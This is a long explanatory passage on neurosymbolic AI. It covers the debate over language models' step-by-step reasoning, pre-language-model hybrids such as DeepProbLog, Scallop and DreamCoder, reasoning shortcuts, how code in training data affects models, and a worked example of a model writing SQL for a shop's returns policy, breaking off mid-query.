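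Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. It pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. It also argued that the models had stopped writing out moves because of limits on output length, and that they could solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

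In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the tests. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs of travelers. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still ran into trouble at around 8 disks even when they could work in stages, so output limits were not the only cause. The original study overstated the failure, but the models of that time did make mistakes when they carried out a long procedure themselves.

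A larger system can succeed despite such mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the strategy and the current position, and the model produced a single move. The system repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one move was three votes ahead. It finished without an error. The voting worked because the mistakes on a single, simple move were nearly independent.

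### Following rules that contradict training

An engine applies whatever rules it receives, however odd. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether language models can do the same. They wrote down the complete formal rules of a small programming language and then altered them. In one version, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, characters from the almost unknown Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols. Eleven models received the rules along with a program, and had to predict the values of its variables at the end. These are some results for short programs written by people:

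| Model | Usual rules | Unknown symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |

Most of the models handled symbols they had rarely seen fairly well, so they could work from written rules. They had more trouble when a familiar symbol was given a new meaning, because they kept applying the old one. Most could also match a formal rule to its English description almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main cause. It still had some effect, as QwQ 32B scored 71% on swapped meanings when the same rules were written in a coarser notation. The problem also matters outside programming, since contracts and statutes often give ordinary words special definitions.

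Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame the conflict with its training on short programs, but not on long ones. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the usual rules and 39% with swapped meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for every step of a program's execution and the rule applied at each step. Even on the short programs, the best result was 35%. Gemini achieved this with altered rules and did slightly worse with the usual ones, so the obstacle here was length rather than conflict with training. These programs took a median of 20 steps. If all of them had taken exactly 20 and the mistakes had been independent, 35% would correspond to an error rate of about 5% per step.

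The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), asked open-source coding models whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. Accuracy again fell sharply when the rules changed and when programs got longer. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which would probably have trouble only with long programs, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 98% on short ones.

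### How consistent the best models are now

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently current models do easy tasks. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Some groups involve editing a string by a rule, and others involve counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when the score required 16 correct answers, four for each variant in a group.

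These figures probably overstate the error rate on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. People with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the groups' original questions, which is below the best models' rate for a single try. The researchers did not test whether people would be more consistent than the models over 16 answers.

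The models' mistakes were also far from independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have gotten 16 in a row about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong on every run. Allowing it four tries raised its success rate only to 97.9%, so voting among repeated answers would gain almost nothing. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four tries raised the rate from 68.7% to 83.6%. Mistakes on different variants of a question were much closer to independent, so asking a question in a different way may be a better check than repeating it.

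About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. On mathematical and rule-based tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 98.3% of the time. Much of this consistency depends on reasoning before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on these tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Rechecking its steps can help a model fix a procedural mistake, but it rarely helps when the model has miscounted the objects in a picture.

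## How did hybrids work before language models?

A neurosymbolic system can use a neural network to interpret a picture and a program to do the counting. In the standard design before language models, a network turned raw input into symbols from a fixed list, and a hand-written program computed the answer from those symbols. For example, a shop could have built such a system to handle returns, using a network to judge from customers' notes whether items were faulty.

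The simplest way to train this network is to label thousands of notes as "faulty" or "not faulty". Labeling is expensive, though, and the shop already has records of which returns its clerks accepted, so researchers looked for ways to train the network from final answers alone. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using gradients that measure how a tiny change in each weight would change it. But if a rule outputs only "accept" or "refuse", a tiny change usually has no effect. The usual solution was to apply the rule to the network's probabilities instead of its single best guess, so that the result changes smoothly with the weights.

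### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test case is adding two digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each training example contains two images and the sum of their digits, but no labels for the individual digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) approached this task with a programming language that adds neural predicates to probabilistic logic. A neural predicate is a true-or-false condition, such as whether an image shows a 3, that a neural model evaluates for the program. The DeepProbLog program needs only one rule: the sum of two images is *y* if the first shows *a*, the second shows *b*, and *a* + *b* = *y*.

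The network reads each image separately and gives a probability for each of the ten digits, *p*₁(*a*) for the first image and *p*₂(*b*) for the second. The probability of a sum is the total over all pairs of digits that produce it:

*P*(*y*) = Σ *p*₁(*a*) · *p*₂(*b*), over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *y*

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the network is half trained. For the first image, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to 3, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. For the second, it assigns 0.6 to 5, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 6. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but only two have a probability above zero: 3 + 5, with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 5 + 3, with 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. So *P*(8) = 0.45. The training error is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80, and would be zero if the network were certain of the right sum.

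A small increase in *p*₁(*a*) raises *P*(8) by *p*₂(8 − *a*) times as much. The ten probabilities for an image have to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Accounting for this gives a gradient of *p*₁(*a*) − *p*₁(*a*)·*p*₂(8 − *a*)/*P*(8) for each digit's score. The second term is the probability that the first digit is *a*, given that the sum is 8.

| First digit | Network's probability | Second digit needed | Probability of the pair | Probability given a sum of 8 |
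|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training moves the second column toward the last. The 3 becomes more likely and the 8 less likely, much as if somebody had labeled the image "93% a 3, 7% a 5". The same calculation for the second image favors the 5.

An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so it can learn little from a sum of 8 except that neither image is a 9. But a sum of 0 can only come from two 0s and a sum of 18 only from two 9s, so these examples work like digit labels. Once the network recognizes a 0, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that add up to 1, and so on.

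Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary neural network that classified pairs of digit images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains that its network had to recognize only ten digits, while the ordinary one had to handle a hundred combinations. The comparison is somewhat unequal because DeepProbLog was given the definition of addition and the other network had to learn it. After a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers without further training, though slightly less accurately because it could misread any of six images. The ordinary network could not be extended this way because it had no outputs for sums above 18.

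The shop's records would be less informative than sums. Clerks accept order A whether or not the laptop is faulty, so *P*(accept) is already 1 and the gradient for "faulty" is zero. The network would learn to recognize a fault only from orders whose outcome depends on it, such as late ones.

### Rules as penalties

A rule can also influence training without being part of the finished system. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty to the network's usual training error. The penalty is −log of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule, treating each output as independently true with the probability the network assigns it. If the rule requires exactly one of three categories to apply, and the network assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the outputs satisfy the rule with probability 0.58, so the penalty is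 about 0.54.

The penalty does not depend on which category is correct, so it also works on images without labels. With 100 labeled MNIST digits and thousands of unlabeled ones, it raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, without logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from pushing the network toward confident predictions. The logical penalty's main advantage is that it extends to more complex rules, such as requiring the outputs to form a valid path through a grid.

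The disadvantage is that nothing applies the rule after training, so the network may still break it on new inputs, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of such systems. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, an answer that contradicts the rule has probability zero.

### The cost of exact probabilities

DeepProbLog's guarantee takes a lot of computation. Two images have 100 possible combinations of digits, four have 10,000, and *n* have 10^*n*. The general problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rule into a compact circuit that reuses intermediate results, but this isn't always enough. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) reports that DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000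 training examples for a task that adds four digits.

Scallop, their own language, can save time with an approximation that keeps only the *k* most probable ways to derive an answer. In the example above, *k* = 1 would keep 3 + 5 and drop 5 + 3, giving 0.42 instead of 0.45. With *k* = 3, Scallop processed 15,000 examples of the four-digit task in 77 seconds without losing accuracy. With *k* = 10 it took 72 minutes, so the explosion returns as the approximation gets closer to the exact answer.

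Some problems also have a structure that lets a program calculate exact answers with little computation. Two 15-digit numbers have 10^30 combinations of digits, but *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds them column by column. Each column involves ten possible digits from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 combinations, or 3,000 for all 15 columns. This works because a person recognized that addition splits into columns and wrote the program accordingly.

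### Answering questions about pictures

Unlike digit addition, which always uses the same rule, CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects, needs a different calculation for each question. Hybrids for CLEVR used one network to list the objects in the picture with their properties, and another to translate the question into a short program in a domain-specific language, a small formal language for one kind of task. For "How many green cylinders are there?", the program would select the green objects, select the cylinders among them, and count them. An engine then ran the program on the list of objects.

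Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA, from 2018, answered 99.8% of CLEVR's test questions correctly this way. Its question network was trained first on a few hundred questions paired with correct programs, then on questions paired only with answers. This reduced the number of programs needed but not the number of questions, of which CLEVR supplies about 700,000 for training. The network that listed objects also needed pictures with every object labeled.

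Li and colleagues matched the specialized CLEVR systems with 51 lines of Scallop. But CLEVR is an unusually closed world. Its objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colors, which allows only 96 kinds of object, and software generated the questions from templates. A photo of a kitchen contains things that aren't on any such list.

### Networks that guide a search for programs

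A second family of hybrids used the network to help find the program itself. The user gives example inputs and outputs, and the system looks for a program that turns each input into its output. The system can try every program in a small language, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length.

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict which of a programming language's 34 building blocks a program uses, from five examples of the program's inputs and outputs. In one example, the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 becomes −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The outputs are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order, which suggests a program that keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The network gives each building block a probability, and a search for the program starts with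 the most likely blocks and adds others if it fails.

Balog and colleagues treat the search time for *T* steps with *C* building blocks as roughly proportional to *C*^*T*. Narrowing 34 blocks to 8 would then make a search for a five-step program about 1,400 times faster. In their tests on three-step programs, the time limit needed to solve 60% of the problems fell from 861 to 27 milliseconds, a factor of about 32. A bad guess by the network slows the search but cannot make the engine accept a program that fails the examples, because the engine runs every candidate on them. A program that fits all five examples may still not be the one the user intended. DeepCoder's language had no general loops and could express solutions to only the simplest programming competition problems.

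People usually had to design these languages by hand. In a general language, even an easy task needs a long program, which is hard to find by searching. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that extends its own language in three repeated phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, with a network suggesting which ones to try first.
2. It looks for pieces that the solutions share and adds them to its library as new functions.
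3. It makes up practice tasks by running random programs from the library, and trains the network on these and on the tasks it has already solved.

When DreamCoder worked on lists of numbers, it first built a function that filters a list, then one that finds the largest element, then one that finds the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list with a program of five function calls, which it found in under ten minutes. The same program in the original language has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

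On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterward, with ten minutes for each problem. Given the same computing time as the best program in a 2017 competition, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for that program. DreamCoder largely removed the need to design a language by hand, but people still chose the starting functions and collected the training tasks, typically 100 to 200 for each domain. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, and every new domain needed its own run.

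### Right answers through wrong symbols

Training on final answers alone can also produce what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, where the network gets the answers right but the symbols wrong. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every digit correctly gets both sums right, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The second network will get 2 + 4 wrong because it reads the sum as 4 + 3.

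The images of 4 and 5 can be read as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives 10 possibilities, and the images of 3 and 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives 6. Of the 60 combined readings, 59 are wrong, but all 60 give zero training error.

More varied data solves the problem for addition. If the training set also contains 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. If it contains 5 + 3 = 8 as well, the network must read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2. When the training set contains every pair of digits and the same network reads each image separately, no shortcuts remain, because two images of the same digit *d* must add up to 2*d*.

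For other rules, no amount of data ensures that the network learns the intended concepts. Suppose the task is to say whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always answer correctly. The driving system that labels pedestrians as red lights has the same problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) gave the first systematic account of such shortcuts and traced them to the rule, the range of the training data, the training objective and the kinds of mapping the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these four conditions.

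- **Labeling some symbols.** This is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case it takes labels for every combination of symbols. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the cost by comparing each input with a few labeled examples of every symbol, and reports much better symbols on both digit and driving tasks.
- **Training on a second task.** If the network must predict the product of the two digits as well as the sum, far fewer misreadings survive. Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct reading remains in their two-sum example, but this is a slip. Swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, so four of the 60 readings remain.
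- **Reconstructing the input.** A second network tries to redraw the image from the symbol. This exposes a network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, but not one that merely exchanges the names of two digits.
- **Changing how the rule and network connect.** Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in one matrix, and find that such design choices strongly affect how well a system avoids shortcuts.

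According to Marconato and colleagues, no remedy that researchers had tried on a standard set of driving images removed every shortcut. A fallback is to help users detect shortcuts with a method such as BEARS, which trains several networks to reach the right answers through different symbols where the rule allows it. If the networks disagree about a symbol, users know not to trust it.

Shortcuts also occur in ordinary benchmarks. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) examined cases where a trained hybrid was right and one built on a general-purpose model was wrong. The trained hybrid had the correct symbols in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, and in none on a test about family relationships. These cases exclude questions both systems got right, so the trained hybrid may have had the correct symbols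 for a much higher share of all its correct answers. Some of the errors came from imperfect programs that gave the right answer only if the symbols were wrong.

### One task at a time

Within a single task, these hybrids removed much of the trade-off. The network could read untidy handwriting, the program applied the rule exactly, and a person could inspect the symbols passed between them. The hybrids could also learn from very little data. In a simplified Pac-Man game, Li and colleagues' system reached the goal in 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while an ordinary network reached it in 84.9% after 50,000. The hybrid had a large advantage because its 31-line program already contained the rules of the game.

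The remaining errors came mostly from the networks. In the test about family relationships, the network extracted only 84.7% of the relationships correctly from the text, and the program could not correct the network's mistakes. Even so, after training on problems with two or three steps of reasoning, the hybrid lost accuracy more slowly than purely neural systems as the number of steps increased to ten.

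Before language models, much less of a hybrid carried over from one task to the next. The Scallop programs for eight kinds of task had between 2 and 51 lines, so writing the program was not always the main obstacle. Someone also had to decide which symbols the task needed, find or train a network to produce them, and collect suitable examples. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, add that designing the operations for a hybrid's language takes considerable expertise and careful adjustment to each dataset. Adding more operations would make the language more general but the search for programs exponentially harder.

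The networks did not transfer well either, because each had learned from one narrow dataset. When Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to images of handwritten formulas, the trained hybrid's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, while that of the hybrid built on a general-purpose model fell by 6. Shortcuts make reuse even riskier, for example when the driving network is reused in an ambulance.

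If a shop had built a hybrid to handle returns and then wanted one for parking fines, it could have reused little besides the engine. A network that had learned to find reports of faults in customers' notes would not recognize "the sign was behind a tree" as a reason to cancel a fine. The shop would have needed a new list of symbols, a new rule and a new set of past decisions.

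## What did training on code change?

A shop that has a hybrid system for returns and wants one for parking fines can now build most of it by writing a new prompt, without collecting past decisions or training a network. The shop gives a code-trained language model the rules on fines and asks for a program that applies them. Where a rule depends on judgment, such as whether a driver's letter describes a hidden sign, the program can call a language model to decide.

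One model now does the work of several components that researchers used to build for each task. Earlier hybrids needed a semantic parser to turn ordinary sentences into formal ones. Dinu, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues (2024) note in *SymbolicAI* that this used to require specialized algorithms and models, and argue that language models learned to do it as part of their general training. The model also knows general programming languages, so nobody has to design a small language like the one for CLEVR's colored objects. And it can usually write a plausible program straight away, whereas DeepCoder had to search through combinations of building blocks.

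The engine works as before, and the same arrangement works with many engines. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey systems in which a language model writes logical formulas for a solver, planning problems for a planner, database queries or Python programs.

### Codex and its tests

The history starts with Codex, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They continued training language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion weights, on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub.

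Two programs can look alike and behave differently, so Chen and colleagues scored Codex by running its programs. They wrote the 164 small problems in their benchmark, HumanEval, by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check what the function returns. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and Codex solved it in 17% of attempts.

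The score, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. Chen and colleagues made *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this estimate over all the problems:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts fail. If one of 200 attempts passes, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@100 is 50%.

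| Model | Training on code | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Not aimed at code | 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-J | 8% of its data from GitHub | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 100 billion further tokens of Python | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | Codex plus correct standalone functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The last column depends on having tests that can pick out a correct program. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 44.5%. The model often produced a correct program among its hundred attempts, but its probabilities were a poor guide to which one was correct.

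Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations, and sometimes applied an operation to the wrong variable. As of late 2026, leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and functions the size of those in HumanEval are routine for them.

### Why code suits the role

Code is formal, so existing engines can run it or report an error. It is also plentiful. The Python used to train Codex came from 54 million public repositories, whereas NS-VQA's question network started with a few hundred correct programs. However, there is far more Python than Prolog, a language for logical rules.

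Programmers also surround their code with ordinary language. A comment such as "refuse returns after 30 days", above a line that compares a number with 30, is in effect a worked example of formalization. Descriptions of functions and tests provide more examples. Chen and colleagues found that starting from GPT-3 rather than from scratch made training faster but did not improve the final result. The English in the Python files was apparently enough for a model to follow HumanEval's descriptions.

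Developers have since made code a standard part of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025).

### Does code improve reasoning in general?

Many researchers came to believe that training on code also teaches a model to reason about other things. The idea is plausible because programs split a task into explicit steps and keep track of values. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model trained on text and code did better than text-only models on most reasoning tasks, few of which involved code. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task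 Performance?* that the model with code had also seen more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion.

Aryabumi and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and trained six small models with different shares of code. These are some of the changes relative to the model without code:

| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
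| 75% | No clear loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

A moderate share of code in the training data improved models' reasoning slightly, but their knowledge declined as soon as code was added. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, puts the best share of code for language tasks at 15% to 25%.

The order of training seems to matter more than the share of code in the data. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on code first and then mostly on text, and it beat the text-only model by 8.8% on reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training orders for mathematics. Training on code and then on mathematics gave 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while mixing the same amounts of both in one stage gave 17.6%. When the models could write Python and have an interpreter run it, mixed training did better, with 19.7% against 17.4% for the two stages.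 The scores with Python are the relevant ones for a neurosymbolic system, so the best training for a model that works alone may not be the best for one that has a symbolic engine.

Petty and colleagues found that code helped most when the output was formal. One of their tests asks a model to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical expressions that identify who did what to what. On sentence structures that were new to the model, the trend line for accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the training data. The proportion of outputs with balanced parentheses hardly changed, so neater notation does not explain the gain. The task is a small case of formalization, which makes this gain more relevant to hybrid systems than a gain in general reasoning would be.

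More code in the training data made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at finding what related words have in common, and at general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. The losses appeared even when Petty and colleagues kept the amount of ordinary text constant and added code, so a shortage of text cannot be the only cause. Across a large set of other tasks, more code made the results more uneven and the largest gains larger, but did not significantly change the average.

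The losses also vary with the task and the size of the model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models with 4.2 billion weights did as well on language tasks when up to 50% of their training data was Python, and much better at tracking changing situations in short stories. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the share of code from 25% to 45% worsened common sense about physical objects, while answers about social situations tended to improve. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, code helped slightly at 240 million weights and hurt at a billion. The mixtures with more code also contained more curated material, such as Wikipedia, and less general web text, so code may not account for all of these changes.

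### Which part of the code helps?

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a much larger experiment, with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and concluded that standalone code does not improve reasoning in general. They separated standalone code, meaning programs without their comments and explanations, from documents that mix code with prose, such as pages that work through a calculation. They then replaced only the standalone code with more of the other data. The model trained with standalone code was much better at programming than the one trained without it, but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics overall, with the largest gap on the hardest problems.

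The model trained without code got extra mathematics in exchange, so this result doesn't mean that code damages mathematical ability. But it suggests that mixed documents, which stayed in both corpora, account for some of the gains that earlier studies credited to code. Consistent with this, Aryabumi and colleagues found that reasoning improved by 6.3% when they replaced 15% of a code-only corpus with notebooks, forum threads and discussions of bugs.

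In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the code used to train existing models with up to 8 billion weights. Across 3,331 training runs, they deleted spaces, renamed variables, shuffled comments, or rewrote programs in other forms. Disrupting the code's structure hurt performance more than disrupting the meaning of names and comments. Flowcharts and pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) often worked as well as real code, although no engine could run them, except when the task was to write programs. The same procedures written as numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst.

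These models learned from code written in response to English instructions, so every example already included some English alongside the code. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning benefits from clearly laid out steps that the surrounding text explains. The separate benefit of runnable code is that an engine can check it.

### When running the code supplies the reward

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the task is to write a program or predict its output, an interpreter can grade the attempt automatically. The model then learns from the results of its own attempts, whereas in pretraining it learns to imitate existing code.

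*Absolute Zero* (2025) takes this further and has the model invent the coding tasks as well. The model practices predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and working out a program from examples. This training raised average math scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version specialized in code. Other code models trained with checkable rewards gained only 0.65 points in math.

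The specialized model finished 0.7 points ahead of the general one, so it must have started about 3.6 points behind. That agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that code competes with mathematics in pretraining, but it also suggests that a model with more knowledge of code benefits more from this later practice. One pair of models is weak evidence for either point.

A model can also benefit from code without extra training if it can run programs while answering. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), ordinary models averaged 52.3% on a task about typing errors, and versions trained to reason with reinforcement learning averaged 57.8%. The ordinary models reached 70.2% when they could run code and had two examples to follow. Leading models now train on code in both pretraining and reinforcement learning and can also use an interpreter,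 so their scores alone cannot show how much each contributes.

### Do hybrids still need their own trained networks?

If a general-purpose model can already read customers' notes, the shop may not need to train a network for a hybrid. Stein and colleagues tested this on five tasks, using human-written programs for the symbolic part. The trained hybrids used Scallop or a similar system called ISED, and their networks had learned from final answers. In the prompted hybrids, a general-purpose model received a description of the symbols and a few examples. The table shows the best system of each kind.

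| Task | Trained hybrid | Prompted hybrid | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% | +11.5 |
| Evaluate a handwritten formula | 96.6% | 71.0% | +25.6 |
| Identify a plant from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% | +31.4 |
| Work out a family relationship from text | 40.0% | 79.0% | −39.0 |
| Answer questions about CLEVR pictures | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 |

The prompted hybrids were better on two tasks and worse on three. A small difference in how accurately a system reads symbols can produce a large difference in how often its answers are right. If errors never cancel, 86% accuracy on sums of five digits corresponds to reading 97.0% of single digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for the trained network. The trained hybrid was also a fairly weak baseline on CLEVR, where NS-VQA had answered 99.8% of the questions correctly in 2018 with more labeled data.

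Stein and colleagues expect the remaining gaps to shrink as models grow. Results from the Qwen2.5-VL models support this: accuracy on sums of digits rose from 7.5% with 3 billion weights to 59.5% with 7 billion and 79.0% with 72 billion. But InternVL2.5 got 14% of the handwritten formulas right with 38 billion weights and none with 78 billion, so size alone does not guarantee progress. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

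The trained networks were more sensitive to noise in the pictures, on both leaves and handwritten formulas. The 3% noise lowered the trained hybrid's score on leaves by 11 points and the prompted hybrid's by 6. The trained hybrid still scored higher on both tasks, but it fell behind the prompted hybrid on sums of digits. Stein and colleagues suspect that the trained networks had partly memorized quirks of their datasets. In one example, a digit that looks more like a 1 is labeled 2, and only the trained network read it as a 2.

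### Correct answers from symbols that aren't there

On the leaf questions that only the trained hybrid answered correctly, its symbols were right in only 16% of cases. They were also seldom right on such questions for CLEVR and family relationships. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination, where the network outputs symbols that do not appear in the input but lead the program to the correct answer. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and right answers that depend on a faulty program.

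The prompted model correctly extracted the relationships from one story about a family, but the program lacked the rules to derive an answer from them. The trained network labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, although this was not in the story, and the program then gave the expected answer. A benchmark that scores only final answers counts this as a success for the trained hybrid.

The evidence on leaves is weaker. The program for this task is a decision tree, taken from a plant database, that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Ten people, who were not required to have botanical training, checked the symbols the trained network assigned to a sample of leaves. They rejected 58.8% of the symbols for edges, 60.0% for shapes and 46.7% for textures. They agreed with one another only modestly about edges and shapes, and hardly at all about textures. The network may have picked up real visual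 cues that these people missed, or the photographs may not show the features the program uses.

### Choosing the symbols and the program

The program remained useful even with a general-purpose model. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the family and CLEVR questions more accurately with a program than by writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy with the program held steadier as the questions became more complex. Stein and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models have largely taken over symbol recognition, but they accept that further training may still be necessary for specialized subjects with little pretraining data or for devices that can run only small models.

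Stein and colleagues think the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols a task needs and what program should use them. People had made both choices for all five tasks. The plant program, for example, used texture, which people could not judge reliably from the photographs, and a better network cannot fix that choice. When Stein and colleagues let ChatGPT write and run its own code, it correctly calculated a statistic from an attached file but wrote an incorrect program for a CLEVR question.

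The shop has to make the same kind of choice. If its program has only one symbol for "faulty", it treats a kettle that failed by itself the same as one the customer dropped. If the shop wants to treat them differently, someone has to notice that the program needs another symbol for the cause of the damage. A code-trained model can propose that symbol and rewrite the program in seconds, but the shop's policy doesn't specify whether the cause should matter.

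## How does a model turn a question into a program?

To write a returns program for the shop, a code-trained language model needs the policy, the question and a description of the data, called a schema. A database schema lists the tables, their columns and the type of value in each column. The prompt doesn't have to include the orders themselves, so it can be the same length for five orders as for a million.

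The system then works in a loop:

1. The model writes a program from the question and the schema.
2. The engine runs the program on the data.
3. If the program fails, the engine's error message goes back to the model, which writes a new version.
4. Once the program runs, the model puts the result into words, or the shop's software uses the result directly.

Suppose the shop keeps its orders in SQLite, a small database engine, and the model's first attempt uses the name "delivery_date" for the delivery column. SQLite stops with an error because there is no such column. The model then rereads the schema and changes the name to "delivered".

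The second attempt might subtract the delivery date from today's date with a minus sign. This works in some databases, but SQLite stores dates as text and uses only the number at the start of each, so it calculates 2026 − 2026 = 0 days and reports no error. The decisions on the shop's five orders would still be right, because the only late order has a note and goes to a clerk. The mistake would show up when somebody returned a toaster from March without giving a reason and the program accepted it.

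This version counts the days correctly:

```sql
SELECT id,
  CASE
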